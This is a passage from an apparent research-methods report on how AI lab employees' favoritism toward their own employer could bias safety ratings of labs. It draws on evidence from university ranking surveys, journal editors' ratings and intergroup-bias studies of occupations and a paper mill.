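Length of service also affects comparisons between labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates by the firm Zeki Data that research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. At those rates, at least 60% of these staff at Anthropic would have joined within the past year, but perhaps only about a fifth at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's own-lab effect would then depend more on what people thought before they joined. Analysts should compare staff with similar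 lengths of service.

### People who changed labs, declined an offer or left

Someone who moves from Lab A to Lab B has seen both from the inside. Researchers can ask such people, and those who move from B to A, to rate both labs before and after the move. If inside knowledge explains the own-lab effect, the two groups should largely agree about which lab is better. If favoritism explains it, each group should rate its new employer higher after the move, or its old one lower.

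Suppose people who moved from Lab A to Lab B rate B 0.5 points above A, while those who moved from B to A rate A 2.5 points above B. If both groups know the labs equally well and favor their current employer equally, the tilt toward the current employer is the average of the two gaps, 1.5 points, and A's real lead is half the difference between them, 1.0 point. Some of the tilt may not be favoritism, because people tend to move to labs they already prefer. If their ratings before the move already tilted toward their future employer by 1.0 point, only 0.5 points of the tilt appeared afterwards.

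A mover's knowledge of the old lab goes out of date, however, and someone who has just made a major career decision has a personal reason to believe it was right. People who declined a lab's offer provide another comparison. They also thought well enough of the lab to apply, so if ratings rise only among those who joined, working there probably caused the rise. The best comparison group is people who declined for reasons unrelated to the lab, such as a partner's career, because people who declined out of distrust would make everyone who joined look biased.

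Favoritism should fade after people leave a lab. But people who leave because they have lost faith in the lab will also rate it lower than they once did, so researchers need to know whether their ratings fell before or after they decided to leave.

Several researchers who left AI labs in 2026 publicly criticized them. The most useful case is Jacob Coxon's, because he worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and criticized them on different grounds. According to Nolan, he thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were locked in a race. He had little financial reason to flatter Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

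However, Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead to corner-cutting later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. In a survey, he might have rated Anthropic decently on current practice but poorly on whether anyone should trust it with far more powerful AI.

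Coxon also told Axios about what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI". That could be a sign that Anthropic's staff rate a rival lower, but it is one person's impression, formed in a short time, of how people talked about his former employer.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", although he thought OpenAI's trial-and-error approach was becoming more dangerous. An employee with his views might rate the lab highly if a question made them think of colleagues and poorly if it made them think of launches.

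Other departures raised different issues. *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI, left over its military negotiations. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* describes two more cases from February. Zoë Hitzig objected to OpenAI's advertising strategy, and Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safeguards team at Anthropic, warned of a world in peril but did not say exactly why he was leaving. Adding up such cases would not produce a safety rating for either company. The sample is also skewed, because people who leave happily for a better job seldom write essays about leaving. A survey should try to reach everyone who left during a given period.

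### Why moves between labs are not votes on safety

Many more people change labs than resign in protest, but their moves don't necessarily show which lab they think is better. In May 2025 SignalFire reported that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These are still the firm's latest ratios, since its next annual report, SignalFire (2026), did not update them.

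Zeki more recently used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan reports that, of those who left Google DeepMind in the 12 months before the August 2026 analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta attracted more of them than OpenAI despite scoring much lower in the AI Safety Index, which would be odd if safety had decided these moves.

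People change jobs for many other reasons. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to commercial products. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible working and a product that engineers like to use. An employee who moved for any of these reasons may think the old lab was safer.

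Labs' size and growth also affect the ratios. If Lab A has 4,000 employees, Lab B has 1,000, and 2% of each leave for the other in a year, 80 people move from A to B and 20 move back, a ratio of 4 to 1 even though both groups were equally inclined to move. SignalFire says some of the flow from DeepMind is to be expected because its team is larger and longer-serving. A fast-growing lab also takes in more people from everywhere. In 2025, by Zeki's count, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7.

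The ratios are more useful for planning a survey of movers. If eight people move from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moves the other way, researchers who find 80 people who went to Anthropic can expect to find only about 10 who went to OpenAI. The small size of that second group would limit how precisely they could estimate the tilt towards a current employer.

### Policy documents without the company's name

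Researchers can also hide or change the name of the lab being rated. They randomly divide staff into three groups and give each group the same passage from a lab's safety policy. One group reads it under the lab's own name, another under a rival's name, and the third with no name. Since everyone grades the same words, any consistent difference between the groups comes from the name.

Suppose Lab B's staff give a passage an average rating of 7 under their own lab's name, 6 with no name and 5.5 under a rival's. Their own lab's name adds 1 point and the rival's subtracts 0.5, so this test can separate boosting one's own lab from marking down competitors. But Lab B's name may raise everyone's ratings. If staff at other labs rate the passage 0.4 points higher with Lab B's name than with no name, reputation could account for 0.4 points of the boost, leaving 0.6 specific to Lab B's staff.

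Inside knowledge can still affect the grades if the question is too broad. An engineer who knows that Lab B keeps its promises could reasonably find a promise more credible with Lab B's name on it. The question should therefore be only about the text, for example how specific a commitment is. If staff prefer their own lab's policy even when they don't know whose it is, different standards are a better explanation than favoritism. They may have joined because they agreed with the lab's approach, or learned that approach at work.

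The main weakness is that staff may recognize their own lab's policy. Removing the name doesn't help much if the passage contains the lab's own terms for risk levels. Researchers can rewrite all the passages in a common style and ask readers at the end which lab they had in mind. Invented incident reports are harder to recognize, and researchers can present them as hypothetical ("Suppose Lab B had published this report") to avoid deceiving readers about who wrote a real document.

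### Anchoring vignettes

Differences in raters' standards have to be tested separately. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed measuring these differences directly with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings show how people use the scale.

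One vignette might describe an AI company that tests each model for two weeks before release, has outsiders repeat half the tests and publishes a summary. Two others would describe a more careful company and a less careful one. Suppose two employees of a lab both rate it 4 out of 5. One is strict and gives the three invented companies 1, 2 and 3, so the lab ranks above all three. The other gives them 3, 4 and 5, so the lab ties with the middle one.

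*Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* describes how to turn such comparisons into a new score. With three vignettes, a rating can match one of them, fall between two, or be below or above all three, which gives seven possible scores. The strict employee's lab would get a 7 and the other employee's lab a 4. Some respondents give two vignettes the same rating or put them in an unexpected order, and scoring these answers requires extra rules. In a survey of labs, an unexpected order might be informative, because it could mean the respondent disagrees with the researchers about what makes a company safe.

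The adjustment can reverse a comparison. King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that mattered to them. As *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* summarizes the results, Chinese respondents rated their influence higher than Mexican respondents did, but it was lower after adjustment because the Chinese respondents had applied a lower standard.

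The own-lab effect already allows for staff who are strict or generous towards every lab, so vignettes are most useful for detecting disagreements about which practices matter. Suppose Lab D is the only one of the four labs that lets outsiders download its models. Its staff rate an invented company 1.5 points higher when that company's models can be downloaded, while other labs' staff rate both versions of the company equally. Different standards could then account for 1.5 of the 2.0 points in Lab D's own-lab effect, leaving 0.5 to explain. Loyalty may still have shaped Lab D's standard, since people can come to value whatever their employer does.

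Individual habits in using rating scales may matter less than shared beliefs of this kind. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that most people space the points on a rating scale evenly or nearly evenly. The differences between individuals were largely unrelated to social and demographic traits, so they should mostly cancel out across many employees. But the study did not consider whether people worked for the same AI lab, and colleagues at a lab may well come to share a view of what "safe" means.

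Vignettes rest on two assumptions, which *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* explains for health research. Vignette equivalence means that all respondents understand the described case in the same way. Response consistency means that they judge themselves and the invented people by the same criteria, so someone who holds their own health to a stricter standard than other people's violates it. In a survey of labs, staff who are more forgiving of their employer than of an invented company also violate response consistency, but that is the favoritism the analyst is looking for. Vignettes remove only the effect of standards that staff apply to every company, so this favoritism stays in the ratings.

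Both assumptions can fail. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* checked them against objective measures of mobility and cognition among adults aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Neither assumption held between countries, though vignette equivalence held within some countries. Comparisons between colleagues at one lab may likewise be more reliable than comparisons between labs.

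More detailed vignettes do not necessarily solve the problem. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* found that detailed descriptions of patients help respondents understand a case in the same way, but may make it harder for them to identify with the patient, so that they rate the patient differently from how they rate themselves. A detailed vignette about an AI company could also resemble a real lab closely enough to trigger loyalty or rivalry. If new employees' standards might change after they join, researchers would need to repeat the vignettes over time. The study did this with its own vignettes and raised doubts about whether the method was reliable for this purpose.

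The order of the questions may also matter. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* (Hopkins and King, 2010) proposes improvements to the usual anchoring-vignette survey, in which respondents assess themselves before the hypothetical people. Employees who have just praised their own lab might grade an invented company with similar practices generously to stay consistent. Researchers could check for this by reversing the order for a random half of the staff.

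### Identification with the lab

If favoritism causes the own-lab effect, the effect should be larger among people who identify strongly with their lab. The survey can measure identification by asking, for example, whether criticism of the lab feels like criticism of oneself. Suppose the half of Lab D's staff who identify most strongly have an own-lab effect of 2.6 and the other half have 1.4. Favoritism would produce this difference, but so would inside knowledge or self-selection. People may identify with a lab because they have seen it act well, or because they admired it before they joined.

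Comparing people with the same role, seniority and length of service helps control for inside knowledge, since they probably know similar things. If inside knowledge explains the effect, it should vary with access to unreleased models and test results, regardless of how people feel about the lab. The effect could shrink as access increases, as Samuel Marks's remark that more senior staff are more concerned would suggest. Strategic answering should depend more on how much equity people hold.

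The main weakness is that identification with the lab is not random, so a correlation between identification and ratings can't show that one raises the other. Researchers can get better evidence by measuring identification before a serious incident becomes public and then seeing whose ratings fall. Suppose strong identifiers and other raters had equal access and gave the lab equal ratings before the incident, but afterwards the strong identifiers lowered theirs by 0.5 and the others by 1.5. Attachment to the lab would be a likely reason for the smaller drop, though the strong identifiers might also have trusted the lab's explanation more because of things they had seen.

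### Result patterns and what they support

| Result | Explanation it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff make few mistakes about their lab's public record, but most of those flatter it | Favoritism | News that comes mainly from the employer, or self-selection |
| Forecasts for their own lab are accurate and not consistently too high | Inside knowledge | Chance, if there are few commitments |
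| Forecasts for their own lab are consistently too high, and those for rivals are not | Favoritism or self-selection | Ordinary optimism about one's own projects |
| The effect is the same before the first day and years later, counting those who left | Self-selection | Loyalty that began with the job offer, or loyalty and bad news canceling out |
| People who moved in opposite directions agree about which lab is better | Inside knowledge | A shared reliance on the labs' reputations |
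| After a move in either direction, people raise their rating of the new lab or lower that of the old one | Favoritism | New information, or a need to justify the move |
| Staff grade the same text higher under their own lab's name, and other labs' staff do not | Favoritism | Knowledge of whether the lab keeps its promises |
| Staff prefer their own lab's text without knowing whose it is | Different standards | Recognizing the text |
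| Staff also favor invented companies that resemble their own lab | Different standards | Loyalty that has shaped those standards |
| The effect rises with identification among staff with similar access | Favoritism | Identifying with the lab because it acted well |
| The effect varies with access but not with identification | Inside knowledge | Differences in seniority or equity |
| The effect shrinks when accurate answers earn a prize | Strategic answering | More careful thought about the question |

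## What universities' ratings of themselves and their rivals show

The magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked American colleges since 1983, partly by asking university leaders to rate one another's institutions. They can also rate their own, which makes this a cross-rating survey. It goes to presidents, provosts (chief academic officers) and deans of admissions. In 2009, leaders of national universities received a list of about 260 institutions and rated the academic quality of their undergraduate programs as 5 ("distinguished"), 4 ("strong"), 3 ("good"), 2 ("adequate") or 1 ("marginal"), or answered "don't know". These ratings made up 25% of a university's overall score. Cardenas, a dean at Trinity College in Connecticut, more recently described receiving the survey when the weight was 20%.

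### The forms that became public

U.S. News keeps the completed forms confidential. But in June 2009 an administrator at Clemson, a public university in South Carolina, said that its leaders rated all other universities' programs below average as part of a plan to climb the rankings. When reporters asked for the forms, Clemson released several with the other universities' names removed. The news site Inside Higher Ed reported that Clemson's president, James Barker, had given Clemson a 4 and no other university more than a 3. He gave 18 a 3, 94 a 2 and 126 a 1, and answered "don't know" for 21. The provost, Dori Helms, also gave Clemson a 4 but rated 29 other universities as equal or better.

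Clemson said the differences between the two forms showed that nobody had told its leaders how to vote. Barker denied trying to game the rankings and called himself "a hard grader". Strictness could explain why he gave no university a 5, but not why he rated Clemson about 2.5 points above his average for the others, since a strict grader would be strict with Clemson too. Different standards might explain that gap. Barker said he had judged the whole undergraduate experience, including whether professors and students had lunch together, and had given some credit for achieving a lot with little money. He also admitted to "some bias".

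Barker's other defense was that one form among hundreds could not move a university up or down. One form does have little effect. If 300 leaders rate a university and one of them lowers their mark from 4 to 1, the university's average falls by only 0.01. U.S. News also drops each university's highest and lowest ratings. But a form that has little effect can still be biased, and the effects add up if many leaders do the same.

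To find out whether Clemson was unusual, Inside Higher Ed requested forms from the 48 other public universities in the magazine's top 100. Eighteen provided at least some of them, and 22 said they had kept no copies. At 15 of the 18, the president or provost had rated their own university "distinguished". Those 15 ranged from Berkeley, 21st in the overall ranking, to Missouri, 96th. Several may have deserved the top mark. Some of the forms were odd in other ways:

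| University | Mark for itself | Marks for others |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin-Madison | Distinguished | New School distinguished, Arizona State marginal, the other 260 adequate |
| Ohio State | Strong | Eight universities distinguished, more than 100 adequate |
| Florida | Distinguished | Harvard, Stanford and MIT distinguished, no other university in Florida above good |
| Berkeley | Distinguished | Most other University of California campuses distinguished; Virginia, Michigan and North Carolina strong |
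| UC San Diego | Distinguished | Pennsylvania, Duke, Dartmouth, Northwestern and Johns Hopkins strong |

### Favoritism, gaming or carelessness

The Wisconsin form put Wisconsin three points above Harvard, Yale and Stanford. Most of that gap came from the respondent's choice of a default mark, though he may well have favored Wisconsin too. The provost had passed the form to a vice provost, Aaron Brower, who had never done the survey before and considered it impossible to answer. He told Inside Higher Ed that he took "adequate" to mean "good enough" and gave that mark to every university he didn't know extremely well. He had worked at Wisconsin since 1986, and his son attended the New School. It had not occurred to him to answer "don't know".

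Careless answers like these could inflate the own-lab effect in a survey of AI labs. Staff at the invented Lab C have an own-lab effect of 0.5. If a fifth of them knew little about the other labs and gave every rival a 3, while still rating their own lab as before, the effect would rise to about 1.1, although nobody had become more loyal. If those employees answered "don't know" instead, and their colleagues' ratings stayed the same, the estimate would remain 0.5.

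Someone who wants to game a ranking has most to gain by marking down close competitors. An analyst can compare a rater's marks with everyone else's, both for close competitors and for universities that are not competitors. A careless rater may mark both groups down equally, while one who favors only their own university should rate both much as others do. Clemson had removed the names from its forms, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its closest competitors were among the 126 universities that Barker rated "marginal". Florida's president gave low marks to nearby universities, but "good" may have been his honest opinion of them. Overall, Inside Higher Ed found little of the outright gaming that Clemson's critics had described.

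Berkeley's chancellor rated most other University of California campuses above Virginia and Michigan. He may have known those campuses better, or his loyalty may have extended to the whole UC system. In a survey of AI labs, staff might similarly favor a company that has invested in their employer.

Ohio State's president and provost returned almost identical forms three years in a row. They may have consulted each other, or one person may have filled out both forms. Either way, an analyst who counted the two forms as independent opinions would overstate how precise the results were.

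### Australian academics

The American forms are anecdotes from a minority of universities. *Self- and Peer-Assessment Disparities in University Ranking Schemes* (Van Dyke, 2008) is more systematic. It analyzed how Australian academics rated and ranked disciplines at Australian universities. Academics placed their own universities higher than other academics did, in both ratings and rankings. Generous use of the rating scale can't explain the difference in rankings.

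Van Dyke calls this a leniency effect, a term from research on job performance, but it corresponds to the own-lab effect, not to rater leniency. Differences in leniency can distort the gap between a single university's rating of itself and the ratings it receives, but they cancel out in the average across universities if every university counts equally and rates all the others. For Labs A to D, this gap averages 1.1 points, the same as the average own-lab effect.

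Van Dyke also tested whether academics overrated their employers more at lower-rated universities, where the scale leaves more room to do so, and found less support for this. This is a reason not to assume that staff at the lowest-rated AI labs will be the most biased, as Lab D's are in the invented data. But the study covered one country's universities, and weak evidence of a difference does not show that there was none.

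### Editors who rated their own journals

Academics also rate journals, and many belong to a journal's editorial board. Peters, Daniels and colleagues, in *Experts' Judgments of Management Journal Quality*, recruited board members of 44 journals and asked them to rate the quality of each of the 44, rate how much that quality varied, and place each journal in one of four tiers. The main analysis used 7,205 ratings from 168 people. The researchers knew which board each person had been recruited from but didn't tell participants this, because knowing it might have led them to rate their own journal strategically or try not to favor it.

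Board members rated their own journal 0.39 standard deviations higher than expected from its reputation, how often researchers cited it, and other characteristics of the journal and the rater. Raters scored a journal about 0.18 higher for each additional article they had published in it. Psychologists and sociologists each preferred journals with more of their own discipline in them. Scholars with ties to the United States favored American journals, but other scholars rated American and non-American journals about equally.

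The researchers found that favoritism based on discipline and nationality was strongest for famous journals. American scholars, for example, showed no significant favoritism among journals in the second-lowest of four reputation bands, but clear favoritism in the highest. This is the opposite of what would be expected if favoritism simply filled gaps in people's knowledge, since most scholars know the famous journals. Favoritism based on how many articles a scholar had published in a journal was strongest for journals with poor reputations, though it was still present for those with the best.

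Peters and colleagues did not measure how well each person knew each journal, so board members may have rated their own journal higher because they knew more about it. The researchers argue that familiarity can't explain their main findings, because some preferences were strongest for the journals everyone knew. That argument works for discipline and nationality but not for board membership, the closest equivalent to working at a lab, because board members' preference for their own journal did not vary with its reputation. Board members may also have rated their journal higher because they already admired it when they joined.

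In a further analysis of 31 of the journals, board members favored their own journal more if its board meetings were better attended. Regular contact with colleagues may strengthen loyalty, which would matter at AI labs, where colleagues usually see each other far more often than board members do. But people who attend meetings also learn more about the journal.

Peters told Fearn (2010), in *'Me' focus skews journal ratings*, that academics showed the same biases they studied in other people, and that being aware of these biases didn't seem to stop them. But the study did not compare people who had been warned about favoritism with those who had not. Researchers could easily test this at AI labs by warning a random half of the staff before they give their ratings.

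### How published rankings shape later ratings

Insiders' ratings may match a published index because the insiders picked up their opinions from it, so a match doesn't confirm that both are right. The history of Oberlin College suggests how this could happen. Oberlin ranked fifth among liberal arts colleges in 1987, when U.S. News based its rankings only on reputation. The next year the magazine added statistics about students and resources, and Oberlin fell out of the top ten. Leaders of other colleges then gradually lowered their ratings of Oberlin towards its new rank, though the college had changed little.

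Bastedo and Bowman (2009), in *The U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, tested whether this happened more widely. They used the 1989 rankings of that year's top 25 national universities and top 25 liberal arts colleges to predict the schools' peer ratings in 2006. They controlled for the 1989 peer ratings and for later changes in graduation and retention, faculty resources, student selectivity and finances. Among liberal arts colleges that were alike on these measures, a 1989 ranking one standard deviation better predicted a 2006 peer rating 0.49 standard deviations higher. The figure was 0.22 for national universities and 0.31 for both groups together.

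Peer ratings are part of the overall ranking, so the two could be linked even if the rankings didn't influence raters. Bastedo and Bowman therefore checked whether the 1989 peer ratings predicted the 2006 rankings, and found that they did not. The influence of rankings also faded over time. Rankings from 1989 predicted peer ratings in 1995, but rankings from 2000 did not significantly predict peer ratings in 2006.

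The labels U.S. News gave colleges when it divided them into four tiers also seemed to affect peer ratings. Colleges in the second or third tier in 1992 had lower peer ratings in 2000 than first-tier colleges with the same earlier peer ratings and similar changes in quality, but fourth-tier colleges did not. The AI Safety Index's letter grades might influence staff similarly. Staff who remember only that OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C may think its score changed more than it did.

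However, the evidence for copying is not conclusive. Bastedo and Bowman controlled for changes in quality after 1989, but not for how good each college already was that year. If other colleges' leaders were slow to notice differences that the ranking had captured, their ratings would have moved towards the ranking even if they had never read it.

The launch of a world ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement in 2004 allowed a better test. Academics answered the first survey before the ranking existed, while those surveyed in 2005 and 2006 could have seen it. Respondents in each survey listed up to 30 universities they considered leaders in their own area, and these answers made up 40% of a university's overall score. Bowman and Bastedo (2010), in *Anchoring effects in world university rankings*, followed 197 universities through the three years. The published peer scores for 2005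 and 2006 included answers from earlier years, so Bowman and Bastedo estimated each year's new answers separately. For example, if a university scored 70 in 2004 and 75 in the combined score for 2004 and 2005, they put its 2005 score at 80. This assumes that about the same number of people answered each year.

Among universities with the same peer score in 2004, those ranked one standard deviation higher that year had peer scores 0.35 standard deviations higher in 2005 and 0.20 higher in 2006. The 2005 ranking had almost no such relationship with 2006 peer scores (0.01).

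Bowman and Bastedo attribute this to anchoring, in which people judging something uncertain start from a value they have seen and do not move far enough from it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African nations belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. A first ranking can work as an anchor because people have few other numbers to start from, whereas by the second year they already have the first year's ranking.

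Errors in the 2004 peer scores could explain part of the result. A good university that received a low peer score by chance that year would probably have scored higher in 2005, and the overall ranking would have predicted the rise because it also used other evidence. But the same pattern should have appeared the following year, unless the 2005 scores were much more accurate. No effect appeared that year, which makes anchoring more plausible.

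Copying can also make staff of AI labs look more biased than they are. Suppose the staff of Labs A to D see the invented assessor's scores of 5.5, 5, 4 and 2.5 and move their ratings of rivals halfway towards them, but leave their rating of their own lab alone because they know it well. Their own-lab effects then rise from 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 to 1.5, 1.5, 1.25 and 2.25, although nobody thinks better of their employer. The agreed scores also move closer to the assessor's, which makes the assessor look more accurate. If staff copied the scores for their own lab too, this could hide real favoritism.

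Staff who rank the top three companies in the same order as the AI Safety Index may be remembering that order from earlier editions, so surveying them just before a new edition comes out does not solve this problem. To measure the Index's influence, researchers could show its grades to a random half of the staff before they rate the labs. They could also have staff rate a company that the Index does not yet cover, and again after the Index first grades it.

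Insiders do not always follow an official ranking. *The journal quality perception gap* reports a survey of British business school researchers, taken before the 2018 edition of a national journal guide came out. Of their 19,597 ratings, 39% differed from the new guide, and the researchers' personal connections to the guide helped explain the differences.

### Applying these lessons to AI labs

Any published score for a lab should, like the agreed score, leave out its own staff's ratings. Self-ratings have little effect on the U.S. News survey. If three of the 300 people who rate a university work there and each rates it two points too high, its average rises by 0.02. But if four labs count equally, a lab's own staff would provide a quarter of its score, and including their ratings would raise Lab D's average from 3 to 3.5.

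Every question in a survey of AI labs should offer "don't know" as an answer, and the instructions should encourage staff to use it. Daniel Fogel, then president of the University of Vermont, told Inside Higher Ed that answering the U.S. News survey properly would take ten hours. He spent one hour, or 10 to 15 seconds on each university. The year before, a colleague had answered for him and marked "don't know" for 156 universities. Peters and colleagues required people to rate at least 41 of the 44 journals, though the average respondent was familiar with only about 25. The survey of labs should also report how many people rated each lab, because those who feel able to rate a rival may have unusually strong opinions about it.

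Gaming is more likely when the results affect a public ranking. Cardenas notes that a college's results can affect enrollment and tuition income, which gives administrators a reason to mark down competitors. Bowman and Bastedo recommend specific criteria for detecting manipulation and criticize U.S. News for refusing to say how it checks. A study of favoritism needs to apply such criteria with particular care, because if analysts delete every form with a large gap between the ratings of someone's own lab and its rivals, they will delete the favoritism they want to measure. It is safer to look for signs of carelessness or coordination, such as identical marks for every rival or groups of identical forms, and to announce the rules before collecting answers.

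Bowman and Bastedo also suggest asking academics to rate programs in their own field, where they know the most. Labs could have security engineers rate security and model testers rate testing. This would reduce guessing, but the people who know most about a rival's work may also compete most directly with that rival.

FIRE, an advocacy group for free speech on American campuses, reports that college administrators consistently describe sexual harassment and poor race relations as problems at campuses around the country but not at their own. They may be favoring their own colleges, but most of them could be right if the problems are concentrated at a minority of campuses. If lab staff said that careless testing was a problem in the industry but not at their lab, their answers would be just as hard to interpret. Researchers would need to ask about each lab by name to learn which rivals the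 staff had in mind.

Some of the problems with the university ratings should be smaller at AI labs. Rating six labs takes far less time than rating 260 universities, and ordinary employees, unlike university presidents, don't officially represent their employer. But lab staff may have equity whose value depends on their employer's reputation. They also have less evidence about their rivals, because they can't examine another lab's unreleased models or internal safety tests the way any scholar can read a competing journal's articles. The own-lab effect could therefore be much larger or smaller than the 0.39 standard deviations by which board members favored their own journals.

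## What ratings among rival firms and ranked groups show

Most of the universities whose forms became public gave themselves the top mark. Staff of an AI lab with a poor reputation for safety may not do the same, because they may agree that a rival is better. Psychologists who study groups of unequal status disagree about whether low or high status makes people favor their own group more.

### Cadets of different ranks

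Boldry and Kashy (1999) applied the social relations model to groups of military cadets who differed in rank. The lower-ranking cadets favored the higher-ranking group. The higher-ranking cadets favored their own group only on leadership ability, a quality that rank is supposed to reflect.

If AI labs followed the same pattern, staff of a lab that outsiders rank low would rate a better-regarded rival above their own employer. Staff of a highly ranked lab might favor their employer on safety but not on, say, how well it treats customers. A survey should ask about each quality separately, because an overall rating would not show this difference.

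But people who rate another group above their own may still favor their own. In the invented survey, Lab D's staff have a larger own-lab effect than Lab A's, yet an analyst who saw only those two labs might conclude that high-status staff favor their employer and low-status staff favor competitors. Lower-ranking cadets might likewise have overrated themselves while recognizing that more experienced cadets were better leaders.

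### Doctors, lawyers, waiters and hairdressers

In *Intergroup Perception in the Social Context*, Brauer (2001) argued that this ambiguity had confused research on status. Many researchers had compared one high-status group with one low-status group, and their results conflicted. Most found more bias in the high-status group, but in one study of American college students, Black participants favored their own group and white participants did not. With only two groups, the researchers could not tell whether members rated their own group higher because they were biased or because both groups thought it was better.

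Brauer therefore recruited 24 people from each of four occupations in a medium-sized German town. Doctors and lawyers had high status, and waiters and hairdressers had low status. He chose these occupations because their members agreed on how the four ranked and knew the other groups about equally well. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each group, from 0 to 100. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the hand calculation used for Labs A to D to Brauer's averages.

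| Raters | Doctors | Lawyers | Waiters | Hairdressers | Own-group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | **69** | 51 | 51 | 52 | 11.8 |
| Lawyers | 58 | **53** | 50 | 51 | 5.3 |
| Waiters | 52 | 44 | **72** | 54 | 23.8 |
| Hairdressers | 57 | 48 | 52 | **68** | 14.3 |

The lawyers rated themselves 53, the same as their average rating of the other three groups. But waiters and hairdressers liked lawyers least, and doctors rated lawyers no higher than waiters. The lawyers' self-rating was 5.3 points higher than these ratings predict, which suggests some favoritism. The difference could be chance, since there were only 23 usable answers from lawyers and their self-ratings varied widely.

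The low-status groups showed more favoritism on average, 19.1 points against 8.6 for the high-status groups. This doesn't establish that low status causes favoritism, because doctors and hairdressers showed similar amounts, and the lawyers and waiters account for most of the difference. Brauer concluded that favoritism was roughly symmetrical, though somewhat stronger in the low-status groups. He found no support for the common view that high-status groups are more biased.

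These ratings measure liking, which needs less justification than a judgment about safety. A waiter can like waiters best because most of his friends are waiters, without believing anything false about doctors. A survey of AI labs could include a question about liking, but the answers would not be evidence that staff misjudge their employer's safety practice.

### Departments of a paper mill

A question about performance is closer to what a lab survey would ask. Brown, Condor and colleagues (1986) interviewed 177 shop-floor workers at a paper mill in the south of England for *Explaining intergroup differentiation in an industrial organization*. The mill had five main departments. Paper making produced the paper, Finishing polished it, Conversion cut it to size, the Salle checked its quality, and the Wharf loaded it onto lorries. Workers rated how much each department contributed to the company,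 from 1 ("not much at all") to 7 ("a great deal"). The analysis of these ratings included 157 of the workers.

The following effects are approximate and come from the published averages:

| Department | Rating of itself | Average rating from the other four | Own-department effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper making | 6.3 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| Conversion | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Finishing | 6.1 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
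| Salle | 6.4 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Wharf | 6.7 | 5.5 | 0.7 |

At the mill, Wharf workers rated their own department 1.2 points higher than the other departments did, while Finishing workers rated theirs only 0.3 points higher. After adjustment for leniency, however, Finishing has the larger effect, because its workers were strict raters and Wharf workers were generous ones. The invented survey showed that leniency could cause this kind of reversal.

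The workers also rated management and the engineers, who did not rate anyone themselves, so both groups can serve as reference targets. Finishing workers gave them lower marks than any other department did, which suggests that finishing workers were strict in general and not just with the other departments. But management may be a flawed reference target. Three months before the interviews began, the company had announced a program that cut about 300 jobs. Every department gave management its lowest or joint-lowest mark, and a department that had lost more jobs might have been especially harsh.

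The Salle had the lowest rating from other departments and the largest own-department effect, as Lab D does in the invented data. Its wages also tended to be lower. Paper makers had the best pay, the highest rating from others, and a small own-department effect. Low status may increase favoritism, but other explanations could also account for this pattern. The Salle's interviewees were all women and the other departments' were all men, so prejudice against women may have lowered the ratings it received. Its job of finding fault with other departments' paper may have lowered them too. The paper makers had little room to overrate themselves on a scale that stopped at 7.

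### Conflict predicts favoritism better than loyalty does

Brown and colleagues wanted to know why some workers favored their own department more than other workers did. They measured how strongly each worker identified with the department, using ten statements such as "I am a person who feels strong ties with" the group. They also asked workers how often they had contact with each of the other groups, and whether they saw that group and their own as working together or against each other.

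Perceived conflict with another group was the best predictor of how far workers rated their own department above that group. Among workers with similar contact and identification, those who perceived one standard deviation more conflict with management rated their own department half a standard deviation further above management. The corresponding figure was 0.45 for ratings of Conversion, but close to zero for Paper making and Finishing. Identification was a weak predictor, significant for only two of the seven groups that workers compared with their own, and the larger of those two figures was 0.19.

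Results were similar in other workplaces. Brown and Williams (1984) interviewed 55 bakery workers and found that perceived conflict predicted favoritism most reliably, while the role of identification varied between departments. Hennessy and West (1999), in *Intergroup behaviour in organizations*, surveyed 112 members of 17 work groups in a community health organization. Members favored their own group when sharing out resources, but how strongly they identified with it did not predict this favoritism.

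These findings weaken the test that compares staff who identify strongly with their lab to staff who don't. Even if both groups show the same own-lab effect, favoritism may still be the cause. More than half of the mill workers said that friendship with the people in their group was what mattered about it. An AI researcher may similarly feel attached to colleagues without thinking the lab is better than its rivals.

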